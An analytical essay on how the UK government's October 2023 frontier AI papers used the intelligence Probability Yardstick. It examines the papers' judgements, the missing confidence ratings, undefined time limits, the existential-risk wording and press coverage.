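# Probability language in the UK government's October 2023 papers on frontier AI risk

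## The October 2023 papers and the UK intelligence Probability Yardstick

The Probability Yardstick is a scale of seven phrases, from "remote chance" to "almost certain", each standing for a range of percentages. UK intelligence analysts use it to state how probable they think something is, and have used versions of it since the early 2000s. The Ministry of Defence uses its vocabulary in public updates on the war in Ukraine. The UK government included the scale at the end of an October 2023 paper on artificial intelligence.

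The UK government released three papers together in October 2023 as reading for the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It covers what frontier AI can do, how it might improve and what risks it carries. Frontier AI here means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The Government Office for Science wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* after six months of desk research and conversations with more than 50 experts. This future risks paper covers the period to 2030. Annex B, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is a generative AI assessment that leaves out military uses, and it is the paper that contains the yardstick.

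Official pages give two publication dates for the UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023). Its publication page is dated 25 October 2023. The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, has the same date at its foot, but its text describes the paper as coming out "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on the subject. Presumably officials put the pages online the evening before the speech.

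None of the October 2023 papers was government policy. The government states this about the discussion paper on its publication page, and officials add in the paper that it does not represent the views of its eight outside reviewers, who only sent comments. The reviewers included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Annex A has a similar disclaimer, but Annex B has no disclaimer or acknowledgements.

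### Who wrote the generative AI assessment

Two official descriptions of Annex B differ slightly. The UK Government's press release called it a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". A few hours later, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the government had taken the highly unusual step of publishing "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities".

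The first description implies that somebody in government wrote the report and consulted intelligence assessments among other things, while the second implies that the intelligence agencies wrote it and stand behind its judgements. The text of the PDF names no author or department, and neither does the web version, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, so the document does not settle which is right. Its note on sources lists research, expert insights and open sources alongside intelligence assessments, which fits the press release.

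There is also some evidence for Sunak's version. UK analysts who do "all-source" assessment routinely combine secret and open material, so a mixed list of sources does not rule them out. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets these analysts' standards, published its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023) six months before the papers. The framework requires all such analysts to use the yardstick in their products. A paper that prints the yardstick, and at one point uses "We assess that", reads like the work of people with that training. But the vocabulary has spread well beyond the agencies. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis*, for instance, has its own copy of the table. It is safer to follow the press release and call the paper a government paper of unstated authorship, based partly on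 intelligence and written in the analysts' terms.

### The seven terms and the gaps between them

PHIA is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. The government set up PHIA in 2005 in response to Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The scale came from Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's assessment arm. In a public note of February 2023, Defence Intelligence (2023) dated the scale to the early 2000s and said that the whole UK assessment community now used an updated form. The decision psychologist Mandeep Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, dates its introduction to the middle of that decade.

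The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published in March 2025, sets out PHIA's current rules. Its probability ranges are nearly the same as those in the generative AI assessment.

| Term | Generative AI assessment, October 2023 | PHIA guidance, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | about 10% to about 20% |
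| Unlikely | 25–35% | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | about 95% to under 100% |

The differences are at the edges of the ranges. Under the 2025 wording, no term reaches 0% or 100%, so an analyst cannot use the scale to call anything impossible or certain. "Realistic possibility" also stops short of 50%, so an analyst who uses it means that something is slightly less likely than not. The term was much vaguer in an earlier, six-step version of the scale, where it covered 25% to 50%.

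There is a gap of about five points between each pair of neighbouring terms. The six gaps take up 30% of the scale, and one lies just above the middle, so under the present rules an even chance has no term. Defence Intelligence says the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". This is a fair point, because with a continuous scale analysts would have to argue over whether 77% is "likely" or "highly likely", and few intelligence judgements could support the distinction. But an analyst whose best estimate is 52% has to adjust it up or down to find a term. Dhami raised this objection to the six-step version, which also had gaps.

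The official reason for using words instead of numbers is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a reader who sees "55%" will take it as more precise than it is. According to the UK Government guidance, a fixed list of terms also stops analysts using words such as "might", which hint at a judgement without making one. Dhami cites work on Canadian analysts who resisted numbers partly because they found them hard to calculate and thought them falsely precise, and partly because they worried that managers would use the numbers to score their performance.

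Readers of the October 2023 papers could have looked up much of this. The Defence Intelligence note, which includes a graphic of the yardstick, had been on the government's website for eight months. PHIA did not publish the fuller rules on confidence and on the form of a judgement until March 2025, though its April 2023 framework referred to both.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts are supposed to report their analytical confidence alongside the probability. They rate it high, moderate or low, depending on how sound and stable the basis of the judgement is.

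Suppose analysts judge it likely that a certain hacking group will attack a British hospital within a year. If they have several independent sources that agree, a long record of the group's operations, and no sign that its habits are changing, they write "likely" with high confidence. If they have only a single second-hand report about a group that formed last month, they may still put the probability between 55% and 75%, and write "likely" with low confidence. A minister should put the same odds on an attack in both cases. In the second case, though, she should be less surprised if the analysts changed their judgement to "unlikely" a week later, and she should spend less before asking them to find out more. Analysts can also have high confidence in a low probability, just as one can be very confident that the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, which is "highly unlikely"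 on the yardstick.

Analysts base the rating on three categories. "Information Base" covers the sources, "Analytical Rigour" covers how analysts have examined them, and "Complexity & Volatility" covers the subject, including how fast it is changing. Analysts then briefly state where the remaining doubt comes from and, if they can, what would reduce it.

The generative AI assessment gives no confidence rating for any of its judgements. A rating would probably have reflected the subject's high complexity and volatility, since the opening paragraphs describe rapid technical progress and a lack of agreement on how to measure AI models.

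Keeping probability and confidence apart is harder than their definitions suggest. Dhami reports a content analysis of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994. The writers regularly confused the two, and 18% of the estimates gave no indication of uncertainty about the outcome they forecast. A paper from the US National Intelligence University concludes that US agencies have generally not used confidence levels for their original purpose, and that attempts to correct this have mostly failed.

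In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) also asks for judgements to be falsifiable, with "a hypothesis, verbal probability, and timeframe". "AI could change the nature of fraud" fails on every count because "could" has no range, there is no date, and it is hard to imagine the evidence that would refute it. "It is highly likely that UK police will record more voice-cloning frauds in 2025 than in 2024" meets the standard. Even then, a single outcome cannot prove the analyst wrong. If she says "likely" and the event does not happen, it may be one of the 25% to 45% of cases that the word leaves open, and it takes a run of judgements to show whether she uses "likely" accurately. The same standards allow an analyst to depart from the yardstick's terms if she states and explains what her own words mean.

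### Do readers take the terms as analysts mean them?

In its 2023 note, Defence Intelligence said that the yardstick "corresponds to the average reader's understanding of each term". The 2025 guidance makes the more careful claim that the terms match readers' understanding as closely as possible. The experiments support the more careful claim, with two exceptions.

In 2015 Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases. They used the answers to build a scale whose ranges followed what the analysts already took the phrases to mean, then tested it on 27 UK analysts. The UK analysts' readings fell inside the new ranges 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the scale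 Defence Intelligence was using and 53% for its US counterpart. Some of the improvement over the British scale is probably due to width, since the new ranges were mostly wider and wider ranges include more answers. Width cannot explain all of it, because a second scale built from the same data, with similar ranges, scored only 58%. The British scale in this test was the old six-step one, so the 56% does not apply to today's yardstick.

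A companion experiment in the same article is more relevant to a paper meant for the public. Members of the public in the UK and Australia read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own table of probability words. Although they had the table in front of them, only about a quarter of their best estimates (27% in the UK, 25% in Australia) fell inside the official ranges. The panel's ranges are more extreme than the yardstick's, with "very likely" starting at 90%, which must account for part of the failure. But the result suggests that printing a table at the back of a document, as the generative AI assessment does, will not by itself make readers interpret the words as intended.

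Dhami's 2018 study examined which phrases analysts choose when they write about probability. She showed 26 UK analysts a series of circles, each divided into black and grey, and asked them to put into words the chance that a spinning pointer would land on black. They used 145 distinct phrases. "Possible" covered anything from 10% to 60%, and nobody used "realistic possibility". She concluded that an organisation should build its scale from phrases people already use, with the meanings they already give them, and should prefer those whose meaning varies least. For the middle of the scale she suggested "even chance". The sample was small, and describing a spinner is very different from forecasting terrorism, but even a small sample could show that "realistic possibility", which covers a quarter of the official scale, was not a phrase that the analysts expected to write it would naturally use.

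Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested the current terms most directly, in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that used phrases from the yardstick to describe how likely various people were to belong to an insurgent group, and asked them to express each likelihood as a percentage. For five of the seven terms, the median answer fell inside PHIA's range: 10% for "highly unlikely", 30% for "unlikely", 70% for "likely", 85% for "highly likely" and 95% for "almost certain". The median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, although PHIA's range for the term is below 50%. "Remote chance", which should mean 5% at most, had a median of 30%, the same as "unlikely" and higher than "highly unlikely", and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. Dhami and colleagues concluded that analysts do not fully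 comply with their organisations' official scales when interpreting the terms, and advised PHIA to drop "realistic possibility".

The participants were not native English speakers and had no table of ranges to consult, which probably made the results worse. But language cannot fully explain the results for "remote chance", because the UK analysts in the 2015 experiment also placed it too high, at about 17% on average.

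### Combining the terms, and very small probabilities

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and a co-author of the 2015 article, has raised a different objection, that people cannot do arithmetic with these words. Decision-makers often have to combine several estimates, but Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that people do not learn how to average or multiply words such as "likely". In their experiments, analysts who had to do so resorted to guesswork and were less accurate.

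If an attack requires two steps, the first is likely, and the second is likely once the first has happened, multiplying the ends of the range for "likely" gives a joint probability between 30% and 56%. That could be "unlikely", a "realistic possibility" or just about "likely". With three such steps, the joint probability falls to between 17% and 42%. A reader who sees "likely" three times in a paragraph will hardly conclude that the whole sequence is improbable, even though it is across most of that range.

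The scale also handles very small probabilities poorly. "Remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million. That may not matter much for most intelligence questions, but when the event would be a catastrophe, the difference can decide whether a government should spend anything on preventing it. Ho and colleagues, including Mandel, made a related complaint that the American scale neglected the extreme probabilities that can matter most to decision-makers. The Dutch results add to the problem, because readers inflated the one term available for rare events by a factor of six or more.

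The official defence of using words is that numbers would look more exact than the evidence allows. That is a strong objection to a bare "63%" but a much weaker one to "likely (55–75%)", which is no more precise than the yardstick itself and lets the reader see the range without turning to the back page. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested the alternatives on 1,202 people and found that numbers, alone or alongside the words, brought readers closer to the intended meaning than words alone and helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. Adding a range in brackets would not help with "remote chance", because the yardstick's range for that term is too wide. An analyst would have to use the latitude in PHIA's standards to state the intended probability, for instance "less than one in a thousand".

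## What the October 2023 papers judged, and on what scale

The UK Government's generative AI assessment uses a yardstick term 24 times in only a few pages. It repeats several points in the summary or conclusions, so these uses come to 19 separate judgements. The table lists them from most to least probable, with the range the printed scale gives for each term. The last column has a date only where the judgement itself includes one.

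| Judgement | Term | Range | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI lowers the barriers for less skilled attackers | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| Risks that nobody has anticipated emerge | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| Developers release larger and better language models | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| Open-source models improve | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
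| The need for physical supplies still hampers sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| Generative AI acts as a "force multiplier" for safety and security risks | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| The race to build the best models intensifies | Almost certainly | 95–100% | None |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% | None |
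| Criminal use makes scams, ransomware, voice cloning and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% | None |
| Regulation worldwide is failing to anticipate future developments | Highly likely | 80–90% | Present |
| Governments lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely | 80–90% | None |
| Political activists and lone actors use generative AI for their own ends | Likely | 55–75% | None |
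| Physical risks rise as AI enters more physical systems | Likely | 55–75% | None |
| The various risks compound one another | Likely | 55–75% | None |
| Added risk from converging technologies arrives late | Likely | 55–75% | After 2025 |
| Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | To 2025 |
| Technological development slows down | Unlikely | 25–35% | To 2025 |
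| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% | By 2025 |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | By 2025 |

"Almost certainly" appears ten times, "highly likely" and plain "likely" five times each, "unlikely" twice, "realistic possibility" and "highly unlikely" once each, and "remote chance" not at all.

Some of these terms commit the writers to more than a casual reader would notice. On the yardstick, "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" means that the chance of full automation within a year or two is between one in four and about one in three. That is an alarming forecast, though most people will take the phrase as reassurance. The yardstick has a different term for a chance of 3%, which the writers could have used if that was their estimate.

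The same probability term can also be attached to claims of different strength. In the summary, AI tools will almost certainly "enable" less skilled attackers to carry out attacks that were once beyond them. In the body, generative AI will almost certainly "continue to lower the barriers" for people attempting such attacks. The summary's claim is stronger, because attacks can become easier and still be beyond less skilled attackers, yet both claims are given a probability of 95–100%. The judgement on criminals could mean either that they will probably adopt generative AI, which was hardly in doubt, or that they will adopt it at the same rate as everyone else, which would be very hard to measure.

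The writers gave all four judgements with an end date a probability of 50% or less, and set no end date for the fifteen they put above 50%. This is understandable, since "unlikely" means little in a fast-moving field without a deadline, while "open-source models will almost certainly improve" sounds complete without one. A generous reader can apply the paper's overall limit of 2025 to every judgement. Taken individually, though, the judgements the writers were surest of are the hardest to score because they have no end date.

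### Where the scale stops

The assessment's list of the most significant risks that "could manifest by 2025" has six entries. Among them, a yardstick term appears only in the judgement on automated hacking. The other five entries use "can", "could", "may" and the verb "risks" instead.

The entry on weapon instruction is the most serious of these. According to this entry, generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The entry adds that other barriers, such as acquiring components and tacit knowledge, will persist, but that these have been falling and AI "could accelerate this trend". The word "can" describes a capability, so it needs no probability. But a minister also needs to know how likely it is that somebody will use such help and succeed, and there is no estimate of that. The closest judgement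 is that physical supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment, which leaves open how often attackers will overcome it.

The absence of "remote chance" also matters here. Analysts can express a remote chance without the term, by saying that the opposite outcome is almost certain, but the assessment gives no dangerous event a probability below 10% in either form. Under PHIA's standards, analysts should weigh competing hypotheses especially carefully when "low probability outcomes would have high impact results". A terrorist attack with a biological weapon is an example.

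The entry on erosion of trust has the same gap. Generative AI "could lead to" public information being polluted with bots and deepfakes, and synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026. Elsewhere, the writers warn that AI "may introduce new risks of failure" if organisations install it without adequate controls. This wording closely resembles PHIA's example of what analysts should avoid, "if x were to occur, then y might happen".

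Other claims are only comparative. The writers judged generative AI "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", which ranks the two outcomes by likelihood but doesn't show how likely either is. It would be true at 90% against 80% or at 2% against 1%. They probably meant that most of the added danger would come from familiar crimes, and stating that proportion directly would have been clearer. They also judged criminals "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware. The comparison seems to be with the scams and frauds in the paper's previous sentence, which are "highly likely", so the chance for malware could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 80%.

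Some forecasts use a plain "will", which is not a term on the scale. In the summary, generative AI "will increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats". In the conclusions, it will "almost certainly" act as a force multiplier by increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. These are nearly the same forecast, stated once as a certainty and once as a probability of at least 95%. The numerical difference is small, but readers can't tell whether the plain "will" expresses greater certainty or the writers just left out the probability term.

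### No confidence ratings

None of the 19 judgements has a confidence rating. In its April 2023 framework, PHIA had already called for a "robust Analytical Confidence Method" and asked analysts to identify the sources that matter most to their key judgements. The published assessment has only a general list of source types and some opening remarks on why the subject is hard to assess. It gives this difficulty as the reason for covering only key risks and only the period to 2025.

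Those remarks apply equally to every judgement, but the evidence for each must have varied a great deal. By October 2023 there were already reports of criminals cloning voices to defraud people. Nobody had comparable evidence on whether generative AI would speed up quantum computing. The terms "highly likely" and "realistic possibility" show that the writers thought one more probable than the other, but not that they had stronger evidence for it.

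The published paper also has no footnotes citing its evidence. PHIA requires analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, so a referenced version may exist inside government.

### Three judgements against PHIA's test

The April 2023 framework already included PHIA's test (a falsifiable hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe), so the test applied to UK intelligence analysts when the assessment came out.

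The judgement on open-source models can be checked against what happens, because it gives a hypothesis (that they will be more capable than the leading commercial models), a probability of 10–20% and a date. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how to measure capability, so they might dispute a narrow lead, though a clear one would be easy to recognise.

The sentence on synthetic media gives a date, 2026, but no probability. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% could both agree that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by then. "Large" is also vague. Writing "It is likely that AI will have written more than a quarter of the web pages published in 2026" would fix both problems, though the writers would then risk being wrong.

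The writers say three times that unanticipated risks will almost certainly appear, more often than they make any other judgement. Although this judgement has a probability, it is hard to imagine what would refute it. The writers don't specify whose expectations count, and somebody has predicted nearly every conceivable misfortune involving AI. Even if no surprise came to light, one might still be undiscovered. The sentence is a sensible warning to governments to keep some capacity in reserve, but it is really a caveat about the limits of the analysts' knowledge and would have fitted better in a confidence statement, which the paper lacks.

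### How long is "to 2025"?

The assessment has four time limits: "to 2025", "by 2025", "over the next 18 months" and "by 2026". The writers define none of them.

"By 2025" most naturally means before the year begins, about 14 months after publication. "To 2025", which is also in the title, could include the whole year, about 26 months after publication. Eighteen months from publication ends in late April 2025, but the count may start from an earlier date. One chart includes Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, so the paper cannot have been finished before then. Eighteen months from that July ends in January 2025, which fits the shorter reading. "By 2026" appears only in the sentence on synthetic media. It could mean by the end of 2025, the same as the longer reading of "to 2025", or it could extend beyond the paper's own limit.

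The difference between 14 and 26 months is large enough to change the probability term. If the chance of some breakthrough is the same every month, and the probability *p* that it happens within 14 months is 25–35% ("unlikely"), then the probability that it happens within 26 months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(26/14), or 41–55% (a "realistic possibility" or just about "likely"). The gap is wider if progress is speeding up. The writers may have had a single date in mind, but a reader checking the judgement on hacking has to choose between the two.

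### Yardstick terms in the discussion paper

The UK Government's discussion paper uses several of the yardstick's terms but does not include the yardstick itself. "Almost certainly" appears once, in the introduction to the section on misuse, where officials judged that frontier AI would continue to make attacks easier for people with little skill. Footnote 192 cites the generative AI assessment as the source, without a page or paragraph number. That assessment has the yardstick at the end and a nearly identical sentence about generative AI in the body.

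Generative AI and frontier AI overlap, but neither category contains the other. The discussion paper excludes DALL·E 3, an image generator, as too narrow to be frontier AI, and a voice-cloning tool or a small open-source chatbot can be generative without being near the frontier. The assessment puts particular weight on the spread of open-source models, which it describes as mostly lagging behind the frontier. Some of the reasons for the original judgement therefore concern tools outside the discussion paper's subject. The change of category may have made little difference in practice, because the best-known chatbots of 2023 belonged to both. But a probability of 95% for a broad class does not automatically hold for part of it, and the discussion paper's sentence also omits the assessment's time limit of 2025.

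Other wording appears in both papers without a footnote connecting them. The assessment attributes "hyper-targeted content with unprecedented scale and sophistication" to generative AI. The discussion paper attributes it to frontier AI, with a footnote citing an article on the 2024 elections. Both papers describe faster and larger cyber intrusion through tailored phishing in almost the same words. The assessment then estimates the probability of fully automated hacking, the only probability the government gave on the question. The discussion paper says only that AI developments "may result in" systems that carry out their own cyberattacks, so a delegate who read only that paper would have missed the estimate.

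"Highly likely" appears twice in the section on cyber risks, once in the prediction that frontier AI will make attackers' information gathering and targeting more effective, and once in the prediction that it will help defenders with tasks such as anomaly detection and security scanning. Neither prediction has a date. The footnotes cite product announcements, a benchmark and articles about security tools, and none refers to the yardstick. Officials may have meant 80–90%, or they may have used the phrase in its everyday sense.

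### Surveys and divided experts

Officials cited outside estimates of the chance of human-level AI, writing that the median respondent in some surveys of machine learning researchers put it at more than 10% by 2035. A footnote lists three surveys, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents, and notes that the most recent was criticised for its 17% response rate.

"More than 10%" is a floor, so it rules out very little. A figure only slightly above 10% would be "highly unlikely" on the yardstick, which would give readers quite a different impression. The surveys also contain later dates that officials could have chosen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), one of the three, gives even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. It defines this as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.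 In the same survey, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability within a fixed number of years.

Officials then contrasted these figures with the view of "many, if not most, other researchers", who do not expect AI to match general human performance within twenty years. Much of this apparent disagreement could be the same opinion in different words, because someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 does not expect it within twenty years either.

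The section on loss of control has no numbers. Officials called the likelihood controversial, "with many experts thinking the likelihood is very low" and many others concerned that loss of control is "a real possibility". Neither phrase is on the yardstick, but a reader who knows the scale could easily mistake "real possibility" for "realistic possibility", which means 40–50%.

The footnote for "very low" cites only Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. They dismiss the idea of machines destroying humanity as a fantasy and argue that it distracts from present harms such as wrongful arrests. They give no probability and do not report what other experts think. The footnote for the opposing view names Bengio, his fellow Turing Award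 winner Geoffrey Hinton and a public statement on extinction risk, but it gives no probabilities either.

Two of the surveys that officials had cited on timing also asked about catastrophe. The median researcher in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median answer in its 2022 survey was 10% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because people fail to control AI, but only 5% for the same outcome from AI advances in general. The второй question includes the first, so its median should have been at least as high. All these figures are rough at best, but they would have given delegates a better idea of the disagreement than the phrases "very low" and "a real possibility"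 did.

### The case for mixing the terms

The discussion paper rightly does not use one scale throughout, because a yardstick term expresses the judgement of whoever issues it, and the government had no settled judgement on loss of control. The government's press release acknowledged a range of expert views and described a shared understanding of the risks as an aim of the summit. If half the experts put a risk at 1% and the other half at 60%, the average is about 30%, or "unlikely", which none of them believes. Reporting the two groups separately is more honest. Survey percentages should also stay as percentages, because converting them into words would discard information and make the researchers' view look like the government's.

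This defence applies to the passages on human-level AI and loss of control, where officials were reporting what others thought, but not to the statements about cyber risks, which they made in the government's own voice. They could have stated in a single footnote whether "highly likely" had its yardstick meaning there. Officials can also report a disagreement and still include numbers, as they did in the passage on human-level AI.

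Officials also had less need for precise probabilities because they were recommending research. The PDF of the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and research is most useful where experts disagree. In the conclusion, officials wrote that the risks require further research "regardless of likelihood". This cannot be literally true, since nobody would fund research into a one-in-a-billion risk while more probable ones went unstudied. But research costs little compared with the harm in question, so it would be justified whether the probability was 2% or 10%. Restricting the development of AI would cost far more, and a government considering restrictions would need to know which figure was closer to the truth.

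## The existential risk statement and the response to the papers

The sentence that drew most attention in October 2023 is in the summary of the UK Government's future risks paper. Officials at the Government Office for Science wrote that "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it is misaligned, or if people misuse it or fail to control it. In the endnotes, they defined a misaligned system as one that can pursue an objective in ways its developers did not intend, and existential risk as a risk of "human extinction or societal collapse". The sentence therefore also covers disasters that a large part of humanity might survive.

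On its own, the sentence gives almost no information about probability. It would be true whether the chance were one in a million or 90%. It means only that nobody has shown the threat to be impossible, which nobody could show about technology that does not exist yet.

"Insufficient evidence" describes the state of knowledge, which belongs in the confidence rating under PHIA's system. An analyst following PHIA's standards would have given both a probability and a confidence rating, for instance that AI is highly unlikely to cause extinction or societal collapse by 2050, and that confidence in this judgement is low because experts disagree and nobody can test future systems. Officials published something like the confidence rating but no probability, so readers can take the statement as a warning or a formality, depending on how worried they already are.

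The next sentence of the summary comes closer to a probability: "many experts see this as highly unlikely". Paragraph 87, in the body of the paper, seems to express the same opinion in different words, with many experts considering the risk to have "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

### "Highly unlikely" on the yardstick

Like the generative AI assessment, the future risks paper has the Probability Yardstick at the end, after paragraph 132. On that scale, "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "remote chance" means 5% at most. A reader who looks up "highly unlikely" will therefore conclude that many experts put the chance of extinction or collapse at 10–20%.

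This would be odd reassurance for officials to offer. The earlier surveys of machine learning researchers had medians of 2%, 5% and 10% for outcomes of this kind, depending on the question. If "highly unlikely" had its yardstick meaning, the experts whom officials cited as doubters would be at least as worried as the typical researcher surveyed, and probably more so. "Very low likelihood" is not a yardstick term, but few people would use it for a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the yardstick's "remote chance" would be a closer match.

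The yardstick reading has some support, though, because officials chose to print the scale and used its terms for several of their own judgements. They thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers could still get data, computing power, money and skilled staff. They thought it "highly likely" that a select few companies would build these models in the near future, and that commercial incentives would influence what industry figures said about AI. All of these judgements make sense with the yardstick's ranges.

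But the paper never links its wording to the scale, and it gives no confidence ratings for its judgements. The statement on existential risk also reports the opinion of experts outside government. It would have the yardstick meaning only if those experts had answered in PHIA's terms or officials had converted their answers, and there is no sign of either in the paper. So 10–20% is a possible reading, but the officials did not state it and the experts probably did not mean it. The scale certainly cannot apply to every phrase in the document, because one "highly likely" is from an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, reproduced as an example, about whether a poisonous mushroom would taste good in Irish stew.

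Even with an agreed range, the statement would be incomplete because it is unclear what "this" refers to. The preceding sentence is conditional on misalignment, misuse or a failure of control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one of these occurs, and that catastrophe requires one. If experts meant that catastrophe has a 15% chance once one has occurred, the overall chance is 3%, a "remote chance". If they meant that the overall chance is 15%, the chance once one has occurred is 75%, which is "likely".

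The paper's section on existential risk also has no time frame, although its scenarios end in 2030. The experts whom officials consulted gave estimates for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks) ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Someone could easily believe the risk is 1% by 2030 and 15% by the end of the century.

"Many experts" is also vague. More than 50 people contributed to the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, academics who study existential risk, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials did not count how many held the opinion, so "many" could mean 15 of 50 or 40 of 50. The sentence in paragraph 87 has no footnote.

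### Why officials gave no figure

The UK Government's future risks paper calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. It says forecasts have to rest on assumptions, may draw on too narrow a group of experts, and may leave out things that are hard to quantify, such as what people could achieve by combining several AI systems or whether the public will accept the technology. It similarly criticises surveys of experts, which go back to the early 1970s, because the questions and definitions differ, the samples can be small, and the people who reply may not be typical.

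These are good reasons for caution with any single figure, but officials did not apply them consistently. In the passage on AGI, they reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068. They also gave the range of dates from their own experts and noted that this was not a representative sample.

For existential risk, the paper gives readers only the warning. Its footnotes cite the 2022 AI Impacts survey and, twice, an essay by Melanie Mitchell questioning whether half of AI researchers really see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but the paper does not report the survey's medians. Officials could have reported them along with Mitchell's criticism, as they had done for AGI, so that readers would know roughly what the argument was about.

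Officials' main alternative to forecasting was a set of five scenarios for 2030, from "Unpredictable advanced AI" to "AI disappoints". They built these from workshops with more than 30 experts and a systematic method for checking which developments could plausibly occur together. They did not give any of the scenarios a probability. They wrote that "scenarios are not predictions" and that they had left out any that were largely benign because they wanted to test policies against difficult conditions.

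### Sunak's version

Sunak presented the papers on 26 October as "a stark warning". He first listed weapons, terrorism and crime, using "could" for each. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this at present, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

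Sunak's phrase "most unlikely" can mean either "very unlikely" or "the least likely of the dangers I have listed". The second meaning would be true even if the chance were quite high, as long as fraud and cyber attacks were more probable. In either sense, the phrase was the Prime Minister's own description of the risk, whereas officials had attributed the low likelihood to many experts and offered no estimate of their own.

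The prime minister's words are weak evidence of what he privately believed. He was speaking to the public with an election due by January 2025, and if he had put the risk at 30%, he would have had strong reasons not to say so. He also had critics to answer. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted on the day of the speech that people had criticised the coming summit for a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks".

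Sunak's proposals, like the research that officials had recommended, did not depend much on the exact probability of the risks. He argued that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act. He announced a new AI Safety Institute to test models, on top of £100 million already committed to a government taskforce, and proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He declined to "rush to regulate". His advice not to lose sleep over the risks is consistent with these proposals, since a government can do much more about AI safety than an ordinary listener can.

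### In the press

Journalists had the papers before the speech, and several led with the sentence on insufficient evidence. According to City AM's *No10*, government "wonks" had admitted that AI could wipe out the human race if wrongly used. This omits societal collapse, the milder of the two outcomes in the official definition. City AM also reported that "experts in the Government Office for Science" maintained that the threat was highly unlikely. The government paper attributes that view to many experts without saying that they worked for the office, so City AM's wording made it seem more like an official finding than a report of outside opinion.

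In Ireland, The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) attributed the opinion correctly and quoted the phrase "very low likelihood" from paragraph 87. City AM had used the phrase from the summary. Readers who knew the yardstick could therefore have taken the chance to be 10–20% from one article and much smaller from the other, though both quoted the same paper accurately.

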